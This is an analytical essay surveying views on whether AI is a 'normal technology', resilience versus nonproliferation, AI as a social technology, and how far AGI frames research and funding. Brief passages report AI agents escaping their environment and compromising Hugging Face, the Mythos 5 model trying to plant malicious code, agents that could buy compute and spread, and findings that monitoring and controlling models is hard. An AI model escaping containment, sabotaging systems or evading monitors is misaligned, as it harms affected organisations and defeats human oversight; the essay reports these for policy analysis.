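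They also accept that other milestones may matter, such as AI becoming able to improve itself, which might cause sudden changes. They want early warning of this, but they point out that definitions of AGI don't capture the ability. Toner similarly wants people to name the particular event that worries them.

### Resilience as the main defence

Researchers who accept this view will spend less time asking how close a model is to AGI and more time asking how often it fails, whether it helps the people who use it, and which institutions slow its adoption. Radiology is one of Narayanan's examples. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The profession is still projected to grow for decades, and Narayanan doesn't attribute this to any identified ability that radiologists have and AI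 lacks. Comparing how accurately people and models read scans would not explain the growth.

The view also reorders safety priorities. Narayanan and Kapoor support alignment, which has reduced harmful outputs and helped make chatbots commercially successful. But when someone asks a model to write a persuasive email, the request often doesn't reveal whether the sender is a fraudster. They would therefore put more effort into defences at the point of attack, such as email filters, browser warnings and staff training.

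Kapoor and Narayanan call this approach resilience. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) defines it as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. The main alternative is nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous capabilities out of most people's hands. Nuclear nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no such physical bottleneck, and that models anyone can download are only months behind the leading ones.

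Kapoor and Narayanan draw their evidence mainly from cybersecurity. Automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them. Defenders used the tools too, often with better access to the systems they were testing, and software became safer. The transition was painful, and the two recall 15-year-olds bringing down major websites. For biological weapons, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

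In their essay, Kapoor and Narayanan respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their account of the economy but thinks AI's risks are abnormal and justify extraordinary government action. They concede that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, because attackers can use AI without first reorganising a company. The outcome depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

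This concession creates a problem for their theory. The defenders include schools, hospitals and grid operators, which have to buy, learn and maintain new defences through the slow process that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. If diffusion takes decades, resilience may too. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government is bad at the funding and coordination required. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested".

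Kapoor and Narayanan's best reply is that restrictions alone would be worse. If nonproliferation delays a dangerous capability by only a few months, people will be safer if they have used those months to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner takes seriously the possibility of thousands or millions of deaths, yet she prefers resilience because she thinks strict controls would be ineffective and would damage freedom. But slow defenders would benefit most from a delay, so the case for resilience also supports some temporary restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time.

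### STABL and the missing quadrant

In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan joined Rishi Bommasani in founding STABL, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, a non-profit research organisation. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the three set out its four theses:

- Advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology that could bring broad benefits.
- The speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in capabilities, will limit how fast society changes.
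- Institutions are a source of stability, but they need serious reform.
- Managing AI's risks requires many defences, and alignment is only one of them. Resilience is the most neglected and must become central.

They also place their view on a two-by-two chart. One axis is whether people take AI's potential seriously, and the other is whether people take seriously the bottlenecks between building a capable model and changing society.

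| | Gives bottlenecks little weight | Takes bottlenecks seriously |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes AI's potential seriously** | Technological determinism: superintelligence will sweep obstacles aside | STABL: institutions must change so that people can benefit safely |
| **Gives AI's potential little weight** | – | Defence of the status quo: technology must fit existing institutions |

In medicine, for example, a determinist expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, while a defender of the status quo points out that clinical trials take years no matter how fast AI discovers drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials take years, but ask whether computer simulations or new regulatory procedures could safely shorten them.

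The chart is useful for explaining the research, though it is unfair to some opponents. The AI Futures Project does discuss bottlenecks, but it expects superintelligence to overcome them, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. It disagrees with STABL about how strong the obstacles are.

The position has changed less than the word "transformative" suggests, since the 2025 essay already compared AI to electricity. The clearest change concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed it in 2025. They said the field was nowhere close to it and argued that obstacles outside the laboratory would remain. Measuring progress towards it is now the first item on STABL's research agenda. Narayanan and Kapoor also call for "dramatic institutional change", though they began by saying that control of AI required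 no drastic policies. The two statements are compatible if the dramatic change is to hospitals, courts and regulators, but reforming those is a much larger task than the word "normal" suggests, and none of the four theses uses that word.

### Common ground with AI 2027

Two weeks before the original essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and superintelligence soon follows. Readers treated the two publications as opposites. In November 2025, authors from both sides published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini organised and first drafted. It uses "strong AGI" to mean systems that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best people, and do almost everything faster and more cheaply.

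The article lists eleven agreements. Five are about the future:

- AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists.
- Strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived in the next decade.
- AI will soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks.
- AI may still fail at simple jobs, such as booking a flight, in 2029.
- AI will matter at least as much as the internet.

The other six are about policy:

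- Alignment remains unsolved.
- AI should not control critical systems.
- Transparency, audits and reporting are beneficial.
- Governments need more technical expertise.
- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
- Rapid self-improvement in secret would be dangerous.

Their remaining disagreements mostly concern what happens when AI begins to automate AI research.

| Question | *AI 2027* authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
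|---|---|---|
| How might strong AGI arrive? | Rapidly, once AI fully automates AI research | Through slow feedback from real use, not in a laboratory |
| What do benchmarks show? | Some are important evidence about automating AI research | High scores don't mean a job is easy to automate |
| When will AI stop failing at simple tasks? | Plausibly within five years, probably within ten | Probably much later |
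| Does safety depend on alignment? | Yes, for strong AGI, because other controls will fail | Alignment helps, but other controls can manage the effects |
| What would count against them? | A decade without strong AGI would contradict their main expectation | Strong AGI within a decade would mean their view had failed |

Narayanan and Kapoor name a result that would refute their view, and say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. *AI 2027* gives probabilities, which evidence can shift without refuting. Between April and November 2025, the three *AI 2027* forecasters who joined the article moved their median dates for strong AGI back by two to four years, to 2030, 2033 and 2035, because of events and improvements to their model.

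Both groups want indicators that could distinguish their views sooner, but these are hard to find. Participants at a two-day workshop in July 2025 looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none.

### The forecasts after a year of rapid progress

The economy of 2026 can't settle whether AI is a normal technology. In the spring, Thompson noted average growth, unemployment below 5% and rising employment even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted this, but *AI 2027* also predicted that AI would spread gradually before strong AGI arrived.

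The shared forecast about benchmarks has held up well. The joint article said it was possible that AI would match or beat the best humans by 2027 or 2028, even on ARC-AGI-3. By November 2026, Fable 5.2 had closed much of the gap with the best humans on that benchmark.

Both groups underestimated AI in science. They expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but the black-hole results and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came about two years before then. A defender of the forecast could argue that these discoveries were not independent, since people chose the problems. Both groups also expected that AI would be unable to work alone for long periods before strong AGI, which fits poorly with Fable 5.2's 30 hours of work on Fermat's Last Theorem.

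Kapoor and colleagues think these successes reflect a growing gap between problems with checkable answers and open-ended work. In their first tests of whether AI agents could conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. This result is relevant because researchers have to decide which questions are worth asking, but it may not hold for long. The sharp rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index shows that progress has extended beyond puzzles and exams, although it doesn't show that AI can run a research programme.

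Later evidence has weakened the claim about control the most. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that controlling AI without solving alignment did not seem particularly hard. Insiders' accounts of unreleased models and the UK AI Security Institute's findings on monitoring have since suggested otherwise. The Mythos 5 incident does support the distinction between capability and power, since the model could not have attacked real targets without the internet access its testers gave it. But it also shows that careful people can grant too much power by mistake, so good control requires more than being able to choose how much power a model gets.

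### Is "normal" the right word?

Earlier machines created new jobs for people, but the blogger theahura (2026) objects in *AI is not a normal technology* that a fully general AI could do the new jobs too. The argument assumes that some jobs exist, that AI will get any job it does better than a person, and that AI can do everything better. The same reasoning applies to any new jobs AI creates, so people would end up with almost no jobs. Theahura makes an exception for goods that people value because a human made them, but expects this market to be tiny.

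Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this, since they agree that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. But they doubt that AI will do everything better than people in the foreseeable future, and predict that many people will have jobs specifying tasks for AI and supervising it. They also have reason to doubt that AI will always replace people where it does better work, because laws, liability and customers' preferences can keep people employed, as radiology suggests. These protections are weaker against a competitor in another country or a firm willing to break the rules, and the AI Futures Project argues that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace.

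Another critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that comparing AI with earlier technologies understates the stakes even if change is slow, because AI might do more than any previous invention to alter what it means to be human. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree about the word "normal". They say "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but it would not have conveyed their opposition to treating AI as an exception.

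Audrey Watters, who writes about education technology, thinks "normal" concedes too much to the industry. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Watters (2026) contrasts the word with the title of Narayanan and Kapoor's previous book, *AI Snake Oil*, and asks whether AI has started to work as advertised or people have just got used to the deception. Watters answers that it still doesn't work as advertised, which is too sweeping after the results of 2026. The objection about power is stronger. Watters argues that calling AI the latest in a line of normal technologies suggests that technology naturally moves towards progress, and hides the corporate and military interests that determine which technologies people build.

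Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly reject the idea that technology determines its own future, and their argument depends on people having many chances to shape it. But they mostly discuss how to adopt AI well. They want governments to promote its diffusion, and Kapoor and colleagues treat resistance to self-driving cars as a case of the status quo blocking progress. A school that decides its pupils learn better without AI would fall into the same corner of their chart as a profession protecting its fees. Watters would ask why the school should have to defend its decision before the company has shown that its product is worth using.

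## The case for treating AI as a social technology or an aid to people

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. Other researchers think it has more in common with libraries, markets and government offices, because all of these handle people's knowledge. In their view, a large model is a social and cultural technology that condenses what many people know and lets others use it. A related proposal is that engineers should build AI to extend people's abilities and help them cooperate instead of replacing them. Proponents of both proposals reject the idea that AI is a separate mind. The sociologist James Evans helped write the main statement of each proposal.

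### Prices, catalogues and language models

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) describes writing, print and internet search as cultural technologies because they let people use information that others have created. It calls markets, bureaucracies and democracies social technologies, which coordinate the decisions of large numbers of people.

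The comparison with AI starts from prices. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a price summarises economic relations too complex for anyone to understand in full. A baker buying flour, for instance, doesn't need to know about the harvest, freight costs or other bakers' orders, because the price already reflects them. Bureaucracies also simplify, by sorting people and things into categories. Such summaries are "lossy", meaning they leave out details that nobody can recover from the summary. The baker can't tell from the price alone whether flour is expensive because of a drought or a war.

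A language model is a lossy summary of a huge body of human writing. During training, it learns to reproduce the probabilities with which words follow one another in that text. Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, explains that a user's prompt then makes some continuations more likely than others. The model treats many different-looking contexts as similar, so it can respond sensibly to a prompt that never appeared in its training text. Treating contexts as similar also discards distinctions between them, which is one reason the summary is lossy.

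A library catalogue only helps people find texts, but a model can also rework them, for example by turning ornate prose into plain language. The model also connects people. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

One critic, William Cullerne Bown, accepts calling AI a "cultural" technology but not a "social" one, because a market yields a single number and an election picks a winner. Henry Farrell replies in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, a post in his newsletter Programmable Mutter, that bureaucracies produce classifications that people can use for many tasks, as models do. Still, a price coordinates buyers partly because they all see much the same one, while two people can get different answers from the same chatbot.

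### Who loses when information goes missing

Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, propose asking what information any such summary discards and who gains power as a result. In their example from nineteenth-century Chicago, a national grain market needed standard grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The grades helped honest traders, but they helped grain elevator owners more. An owner could buy low-grade grain, mix in just enough good grain to reach a higher grade, and sell the mixture at the higher grade's price. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain how such a technical-looking system was cheating them.

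| Summary | What it condenses | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | Supply, demand and costs | Damage from carbon emissions |
| Central banks' main indicators | The financial economy | The instability in housing before the 2008 crisis |
| Grain grades | The quality of many farmers' crops | Differences within a grade |
| Language model | A vast body of writing | Unusual cases and fine distinctions |

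Models tend to be most accurate about situations that are common in their training data, so heavy use of them could make culture more uniform. Farrell and colleagues compare this to Max Weber's fear that markets and bureaucracies would flatten social life, and contrast it with John Stuart Mill's hope that trade would expose people to other ways of living. They think systems where models with different perspectives debate each other could be a remedy.

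On this view, the main dangers are misinformation, uniformity and concentrated power. Writers and publishers need each other, but each profits by paying the other less, and a few companies that own models trained on other people's writing are in a strong position to keep the gains. Farrell and colleagues point out that societies restrained earlier technologies with libel laws, peer review and deposit insurance, but only after people worked to establish them.

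### Why AGI would not cure bureaucracy

Some writers expect AGI to give governments a bureaucracy without the usual failings. Farrell and Shalizi say these writers treat a bureaucracy as a chain of command whose main fault is that lower officials don't carry out decisions made at the top. If that were the only problem, obedient AI systems would solve it.

But bureaucracies also have to serve aims that nobody can measure on a common scale. A benefits office, for example, should pay people quickly, refuse fraudulent claims, treat similar cases alike and make allowances for unusual ones. Paying faster may let through more fraud, and applying rules strictly may mean overlooking real hardship. Farrell and Shalizi say that designers in this position "satisfice", Herbert Simon's word for settling for an arrangement that is good enough. Even with a highly intelligent system, someone has to decide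 how much fraud to accept in return for faster payments.

This argument is convincing for conflicts between values, because it doesn't depend on how capable AI becomes. It is weaker when the conflict comes from a shortage of time or information. An AI system that could check every claim thoroughly in a minute would let the office pay quickly and still catch fraud, although people would still disagree about who deserves help.

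AI could also make it harder for the people in charge to see problems. In Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, so the central authorities took too much grain and more than 30 million people starved. Farrell and Shalizi note that developers of Chinese models such as DeepSeek train them to avoid direct answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre. A government that relied on such models might coordinate its officials more easily but leave them less able to notice problems.

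Farrell's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, published on Programmable Mutter, argues that speculation about AGI helped inspire DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut back the US federal administration. Farrell accepts that DOGE had many other causes, and it would be hard to show how much this one contributed. The post is more useful for distinguishing two kinds of reform, either of which AI might support. DOGE's supporters wanted officials to answer to the people at the top, while other reformers want officials to have more freedom to respond to the public.

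### Building AI to work with people

The proposal to build AI as an aid to people predates ChatGPT by about a year. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) criticises the leading laboratories for designing AI to compete with human abilities, valuing its autonomy, and concentrating money and decisions in a small group of engineers.

Engineers who take human performance as their target tend to build substitutes for people. Video conferencing helps people communicate without imitating any human ability. The paper treats AlphaFold as a model of good AI research because computers were already better than people at predicting protein structures and medical scientists could use the results. The paper also suggests that machines near the human level harm workers most, and that machines far above it don't significantly substitute for labour. That seems doubtful, since the paper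 itself describes how calculating machines replaced the human "computers" they far surpassed.

Siddarth and colleagues take their main economic evidence from research by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo on the United States. From 1947 to 1987, technology created new tasks for workers about as fast as it took over old ones. After 1987, it took over tasks faster than it created them, and workers' share of national income fell. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 50% to 70% of the rise in wage inequality to automation. But Siddarth and colleagues acknowledge that this automation didn't use the tools now called AI. The figures show that the direction of technology can hurt workers, but they don't show that the pursuit of AGI has done so.

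The criticism of autonomy leads to a different approach to safety. Siddarth and colleagues complain that the same field calls for powerful autonomous systems and warns that they are the greatest long-term danger. They would rather build limited systems that depend on people, which are less able to cause disaster by pursuing a badly chosen measure. Their complaint is a strong objection to a company that both builds autonomous systems and warns about them, but a weaker one to researchers preparing for systems that others may build.

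The paper compares the centralisation of AI development to Soviet planning. It notes that Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI when OpenAI had about 150 employees. Per employee, that was roughly as much money as the Soviet planning agency directed in 1975. The paper predicts that small groups of engineers will fail as Soviet planners did, because they can't take in enough knowledge from the people affected. The comparison leaves out competition, which lets dissatisfied customers leave OpenAI for a rival. The paper's examples of alternatives are Wikipedia and Taiwan's digital democracy project, in which many people contribute and help set the goals.

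### Does a person with the tool do better than either alone?

If the aim is to help people, researchers have to test the person and the system together. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 80 of 100 patients correctly, and two AI systems each get 85 right, so they would score the same on a benchmark. One system makes all its mistakes on patients the doctor also gets wrong, so the pair can't get more than 85 right. The other makes all its mistakes on patients the doctor gets right, so the pair could in principle get all 100.

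The doctor would also need to know when to trust the system, because often overruling its correct answers could make the pair worse than the system alone. A proper trial would therefore compare the doctor alone, the system alone and the two together on similar patients. Siddarth and colleagues cite work by Bryan Wilder, Eric Horvitz and Ece Kamar on optimising AI for how well it complements people. As AI improves, people may have less to add, and the case for keeping them involved will then rest more on their right to take part in decisions.

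### Institutions for people and agents

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas extend the social view to AI agents. They expect progress to come from "centaurs", mixed human-AI groups in which one person might direct many agents or one AI system might serve many people.

Evans and colleagues support this with a study of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, whose written reasoning resembled a debate among several points of view. The researchers deliberately encouraged this pattern and found that it helped explain the models' accuracy on hard problems. Evans and colleagues conclude that research on human teams, including their size, hierarchy and division of labour, could help engineers design better AI. The study is good evidence that internal debate helps a model reason, but it should not much reassure someone who fears a single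 powerful system, because a model that reasons this way can still act as a single system.

The paper also proposes "institutional alignment". Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of their answers, which Evans and colleagues compare to a parent correcting a child. They doubt this can work for billions of agents. A courtroom works because the judge, lawyers and jury have defined roles, whoever fills them, and agents could have similar roles and checks. For instance, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring system for discrimination. Such checks would be weaker if the two systems had similar training and shared blind spots.

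Evans's position has shifted. The *Science* article said that large models should not be viewed primarily as intelligent agents, but the 2026 paper predicts that most of the "socially intelligent minds" in future institutions will be non-biological.

### Agents that prove new theorems

Farrell and colleagues wrote that scaling would not turn large models into agents, by which they meant systems that can act on a changing world, revise their picture of it and set new goals. Some AI systems now work on a task for many hours, and Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician has used an unreleased Claude model to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Both seem to go beyond passing on existing knowledge.

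The economist Tyler Cowen put an early version of this objection to Alison Gopnik in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (2025). Gopnik answered that reasoning models find patterns in how people have solved problems and reproduce them elsewhere. She compared a model to the legal code, which holds more law than any lawyer knows but isn't a lawyer. She said she would be impressed if models designed experiments that revealed something new about the world, and Cowen replied that they already did this in biology.

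Gopnik's answer explains how a program trained on text could solve an unfamiliar problem, but no library contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Human mathematicians also learn their methods from other people, so learning patterns of reasoning doesn't rule out discovery. Her test about experiments is more demanding in one respect because, unlike a proof, it requires contact with the physical world. Chen and colleagues cite hypotheses in *Nature* that experiments later confirmed, and these come close to meeting the test. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik had already tested part of the question by asking whether models could discover new tools and causal structures, and comparing their responses with children's.

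Shalizi argues that, because of how models work, telling one to be an agent only makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent. But developers no longer train models only to imitate text. Evans and colleagues describe training that rewards a model solely for reasoning accurately, and a model that has learned by succeeding at tasks may pursue them persistently. Whether a model has real goals also matters less for safety than Shalizi suggests. The malicious code that Mythos 5 tried to plant could have done the same damage either way.

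A story that Shalizi tells is a better defence of the social view. In January 1956 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wanted to try out their theorem-proving program, but their computer hadn't arrived. They gave instruction cards to some graduate students and to Simon's wife and three children, and each person acted as one part of the program. The group proved the theorems, though no participant had to understand the whole proof. An organised process can therefore achieve something that none of its parts could. But Newell and Simon had written the rules themselves, whereas nobody wrote out the steps by which a modern model finds a proof.

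In *The marionette theater of AI*, Underwood points out that AI agents on social media depend on a human patron who pays for the computer and sets their policies. This dependence helps identify who is responsible for the systems, but it doesn't show that they aren't agents, since employees also depend on somebody else's money and rules. In *ai as a social technology by henry farell*, notes on one of Farrell's talks, a listener calls the dismissal of near-term AGI the biggest weakness in the position. The results of 2026 have strengthened that criticism.

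Farrell and colleagues could accept that some models are agents and still ask whose knowledge the models condense and who profits, but they would find it harder to keep treating loss of control as a problem for hypothetical future systems. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) is closer to Evans's recent work. It argues that widely used language models are becoming social actors because their behaviour influences how people behave. This definition is loose, since prices influence behaviour too. But it leads researchers to ask what happens when people act on a model's advice and developers then train the next model on records of what those people did, a question that individual tests miss.

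## Is AGI the default frame in research and funding?

The idea that AI is mainly a mind in the making may be less common than critics such as Farrell, Evans and their colleagues suppose. Several of the largest companies name AGI or superintelligence as their goal and have used that goal to raise money. Public research programmes more often promise practical benefits. Nobody has reliably counted how many papers mention AGI. In surveys, many researchers expected AGI, but few made it their first priority or their greatest worry.

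### Company strategy

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have named AGI as an aim, but a stated aim doesn't show how a company spends its budget. Engineers who make a chatbot cheaper to run might describe the same work as a step towards AGI or as a product improvement. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft is better evidence, because for several years its terms would have changed who could sell the technology if AGI arrived.

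By 2026 some people inside the companies were describing the goal and the danger more specifically. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement warns that the companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of progress. It doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and follows Toner's advice that people name the particular event they expect to matter.

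The signatories' comments suggest that they don't all share a frame. Shengjia Zhao writes that AI will soon exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Laura Weidinger writes that AI could be as transformational as electricity, a comparison Narayanan and Kapoor also make. People with either view could support the same request. Because employees chose whether to sign, we can't tell from the statement what share of them agree with it.

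A specific incident can also change a company's plans without any judgement about AGI. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI paused parts of its work on frontier models after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, has since described the further danger of agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. To decide whether a model could do this, testers would need to know how skilled it was at hacking and commerce, but not whether it was AGI.

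Companies may therefore use the word "AGI" less in their strategies but keep much of the frame. A company that aims to automate AI research still judges its progress by how close it is to a future threshold.

### Private investment

Critics say talk of AGI attracts capital. Checking this requires knowing what companies told investors and what else investors might have been paying for.

In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion over four years on AI infrastructure in the United States, beginning with $100 billion. They said it would secure American leadership in AI, create hundreds of thousands of jobs and benefit national security. They also said they looked forward to building AI, "and in particular AGI", for the benefit of humanity. AGI was one of several reasons for the plan, and the data centres would be useful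 without it, since the same computers can train new models or run existing ones for paying customers.

OpenAI gave AGI more prominence two months later, when it announced a $40 billion investment under the title "New funding to build towards AGI". But it also reported in the announcement that 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, so an investor who thought AGI was impossible could still have wanted a share of the business.

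Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, more clearly raised money on a promise. It said it had "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence, and raised $1 billion in September 2024 when it had nothing to sell. Its investors can't have based their decision on sales, but they may have expected a larger company to buy it for its staff.

Anthropic's funding announcement of September 2025 emphasised sales much more. The company raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion, and reported its annualised revenue had grown from about $1 billion to more than $5 billion in eight months. The valuation was about 37 times the revenue, so investors were mostly paying for growth that hadn't happened yet. That doesn't show they expected AGI, because any business that grows fivefold in eight months can command a high price.

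These announcements show that companies used the promise of AGI to raise money, but not how much of the money depended on it. Working that out would require knowing how much each investor would have invested without that promise, and many probably wanted both the sales and the chance of something larger.

### Public funding

Governments have sometimes considered funding AGI directly. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. The recommendation made AGI itself the explicit goal, but it did not allocate any money.

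Large public programmes have tended to state aims other than AGI. The US National Science Foundation funds a network of AI research institutes, many of which focus on applying AI in a field such as farming or education, and announced another $100 million for it in July 2025. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched that November, is meant to speed up scientific discovery by combining AI with the data and supercomputers of the national laboratories. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for adoption, including the use of AI devices and agents across more than 70% of the relevant market by 2027. China could meet that target without progress towards AGI.

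Stated aims are imperfect evidence here too. A grant for AI in farming may pay for general methods, and a supercomputer bought for scientists can train a chatbot. Governments also have the frame of national rivalry, which can lead to the same policies as the AGI frame. Axios reports that the Trump administration resists a pause because it thinks China wouldn't pause, an argument that applies to any technology both countries want.

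Public funding is also much smaller than the companies' planned spending. Stargate's planned budget was 5,000 times the amount the National Science Foundation announced. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since Stargate's covers construction and the foundation's covers research grants, but the gap helps explain why the companies' descriptions of AI are so much better known than a public agency's.

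### Published papers

No one has reliably counted how often papers about language models mention AGI in their titles, abstracts or full text, so the claim that AGI has become the field's north-star goal lacks the most obvious evidence.

A useful count would report titles, abstracts and full texts separately. A paper with AGI in its title is usually about AGI, and an abstract may use the term to explain why the work matters. The full text may mention it only in a sentence of the introduction or in the title of a cited work. Somebody would also have to read a sample of the papers, because a simple search would include Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' attack on the AGI goal, which might then be mistaken for support.

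The material for such a study exists. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) compiled 43,325 papers posted online between January 2020 and February 2024 in four categories covering AI, machine learning, computer vision and language. They collected the papers to get researchers' names for a survey and didn't search them for AGI. A researcher could search a newer set of papers to see whether the term spread after ChatGPT's release, and whether companies' papers use it more than universities' do.

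A report on the future of AI research offers weaker evidence. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked 24 experienced researchers to lead it. AAAI (2025) gave AGI one of 17 chapters, alongside subjects such as hardware, robotics and sustainability, and called factuality and trustworthiness the largest topic in AI research. A researcher can work on factuality by counting a model's false statements, without asking how close the model is to human ability. The choice of chapters reflects the panel's judgement, though, not the number of papers on each subject.

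Searching the same report for "AGI" would miss some uses of the frame. According to its chapter on robots, nobody can yet build a robot that performs at human level across a broad range of tasks. That statement measures progress by the distance to something very like AGI without using the term.

For the report, AAAI asked its community how valuable it was for research on reasoning to focus on the human level. Of those who answered, 47% said it was essential and 41.6% said it was valuable. The figures for reasoning in particular domains were similar, at 42.8% and 49.6%, so most respondents must have supported both. This suggests that general ability was an important goal for these researchers but did not displace narrower goals.

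### Three surveys from before 2026

Three large surveys, including AAAI's, show what researchers thought before the advances of 2026. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that has asked AI researchers for forecasts since 2016. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) asked about hopes, worries and responsibilities instead.

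| Survey | When | Who took part | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | Authors at six leading conferences and journals | 2,778 | 15% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June and July 2024 | Authors of AI papers posted online | 4,260 | 7.6% |
| AAAI | Published March 2025 | AAAI's community | 475 | None given in its account of the sample |

The UCL response rate counts everyone who began the survey. The team invited 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 started and 5,318 finished, and it analysed 4,260 responses after checking for consent. The published results therefore come from about 4.3% of those invited. Low response rates are common in large surveys of specialists and don't prove that the results are wrong. But people who think a lot about AI's dangers, or who are tired of hearing about them, may be more willing to take a survey on the subject.

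About 77% of the UCL respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and 67% of the AAAI respondents gave academia as their main affiliation. Neither survey therefore provides much evidence of opinion inside the companies that build the largest models.

### What AAAI's respondents thought of AGI

In the AAAI survey, 77% of respondents prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23% prioritized the direct pursuit of AGI. Salvaggio used this result to argue that the field does not share the companies' goal. The result shows that most respondents did not want AGI pursued without regard to risk, but it gives little indication of how many of the 77% also wanted AGI, since someone can want both AGI and acceptable risks.

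Other answers suggest that many did not object to it. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* reports that 70% opposed halting AGI research until full safety mechanisms exist, and that 82% thought AGI should be publicly owned if private companies developed it. Respondents could choose which subjects to answer questions on (slightly over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose robotics), so the percentages on AGI may come from fewer than 475 people.

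The survey also found that 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. News reports overstated this result. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* presented doubt about scaling as doubt about language models in general, though developers could also improve these models by training them differently. TechSpot's headline called scaling a losing strategy, though a company could profit from a larger model without reaching AGI.

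Part of the doubt came from a belief that human-level reasoning would need symbolic techniques, which use explicit rules and logic. Of those who answered AAAI's questions on reasoning, 61.8% estimated that at least half of the techniques needed would have to be symbolic. Language models have since produced proofs that few mathematicians could, which makes that estimate look too high. The proofs don't settle the question about scaling, because developers have changed their training methods as well as making models larger.

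### Is AGI inevitable?

The UCL team asked researchers whether they agreed that AGI "is inevitable", and 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. The team deliberately gave no definition of AGI, so two people who agreed may have been expecting very different machines. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because the word "inevitable" means that someone who thinks AGI is likely but that governments could prevent it should disagree, as should someone who thinks it is impossible.

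Despite this vagueness, the answers were associated with different worries. About 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Hype was the greatest worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. The first group also named privacy more often (5% compared with 2%), which is harder to explain. A single survey can't show whether the AGI frame leads people to worry about extinction or whether people who already worry about powerful machines are readier to believe in AGI.

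The AGI frame can go with enthusiasm about AI as well as alarm. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 40% of the UCL respondents disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed. Those who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to favour speed and to see more benefits than risks.

A majority also thought the technology industry had too much influence on AI research priorities. When asked how government funding should change, respondents clearly favoured healthcare and education over military AI. These preferences are closer to the stated aims of public programmes than to those of the companies.

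### Naming one worry and denying the others

The best-known UCL result comes from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Members of the team read and categorized 3,718 answers. Only 3.4%, about 126 people, named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse with 9.9%, misinformation with 8.8% and jobs with 7.1%.

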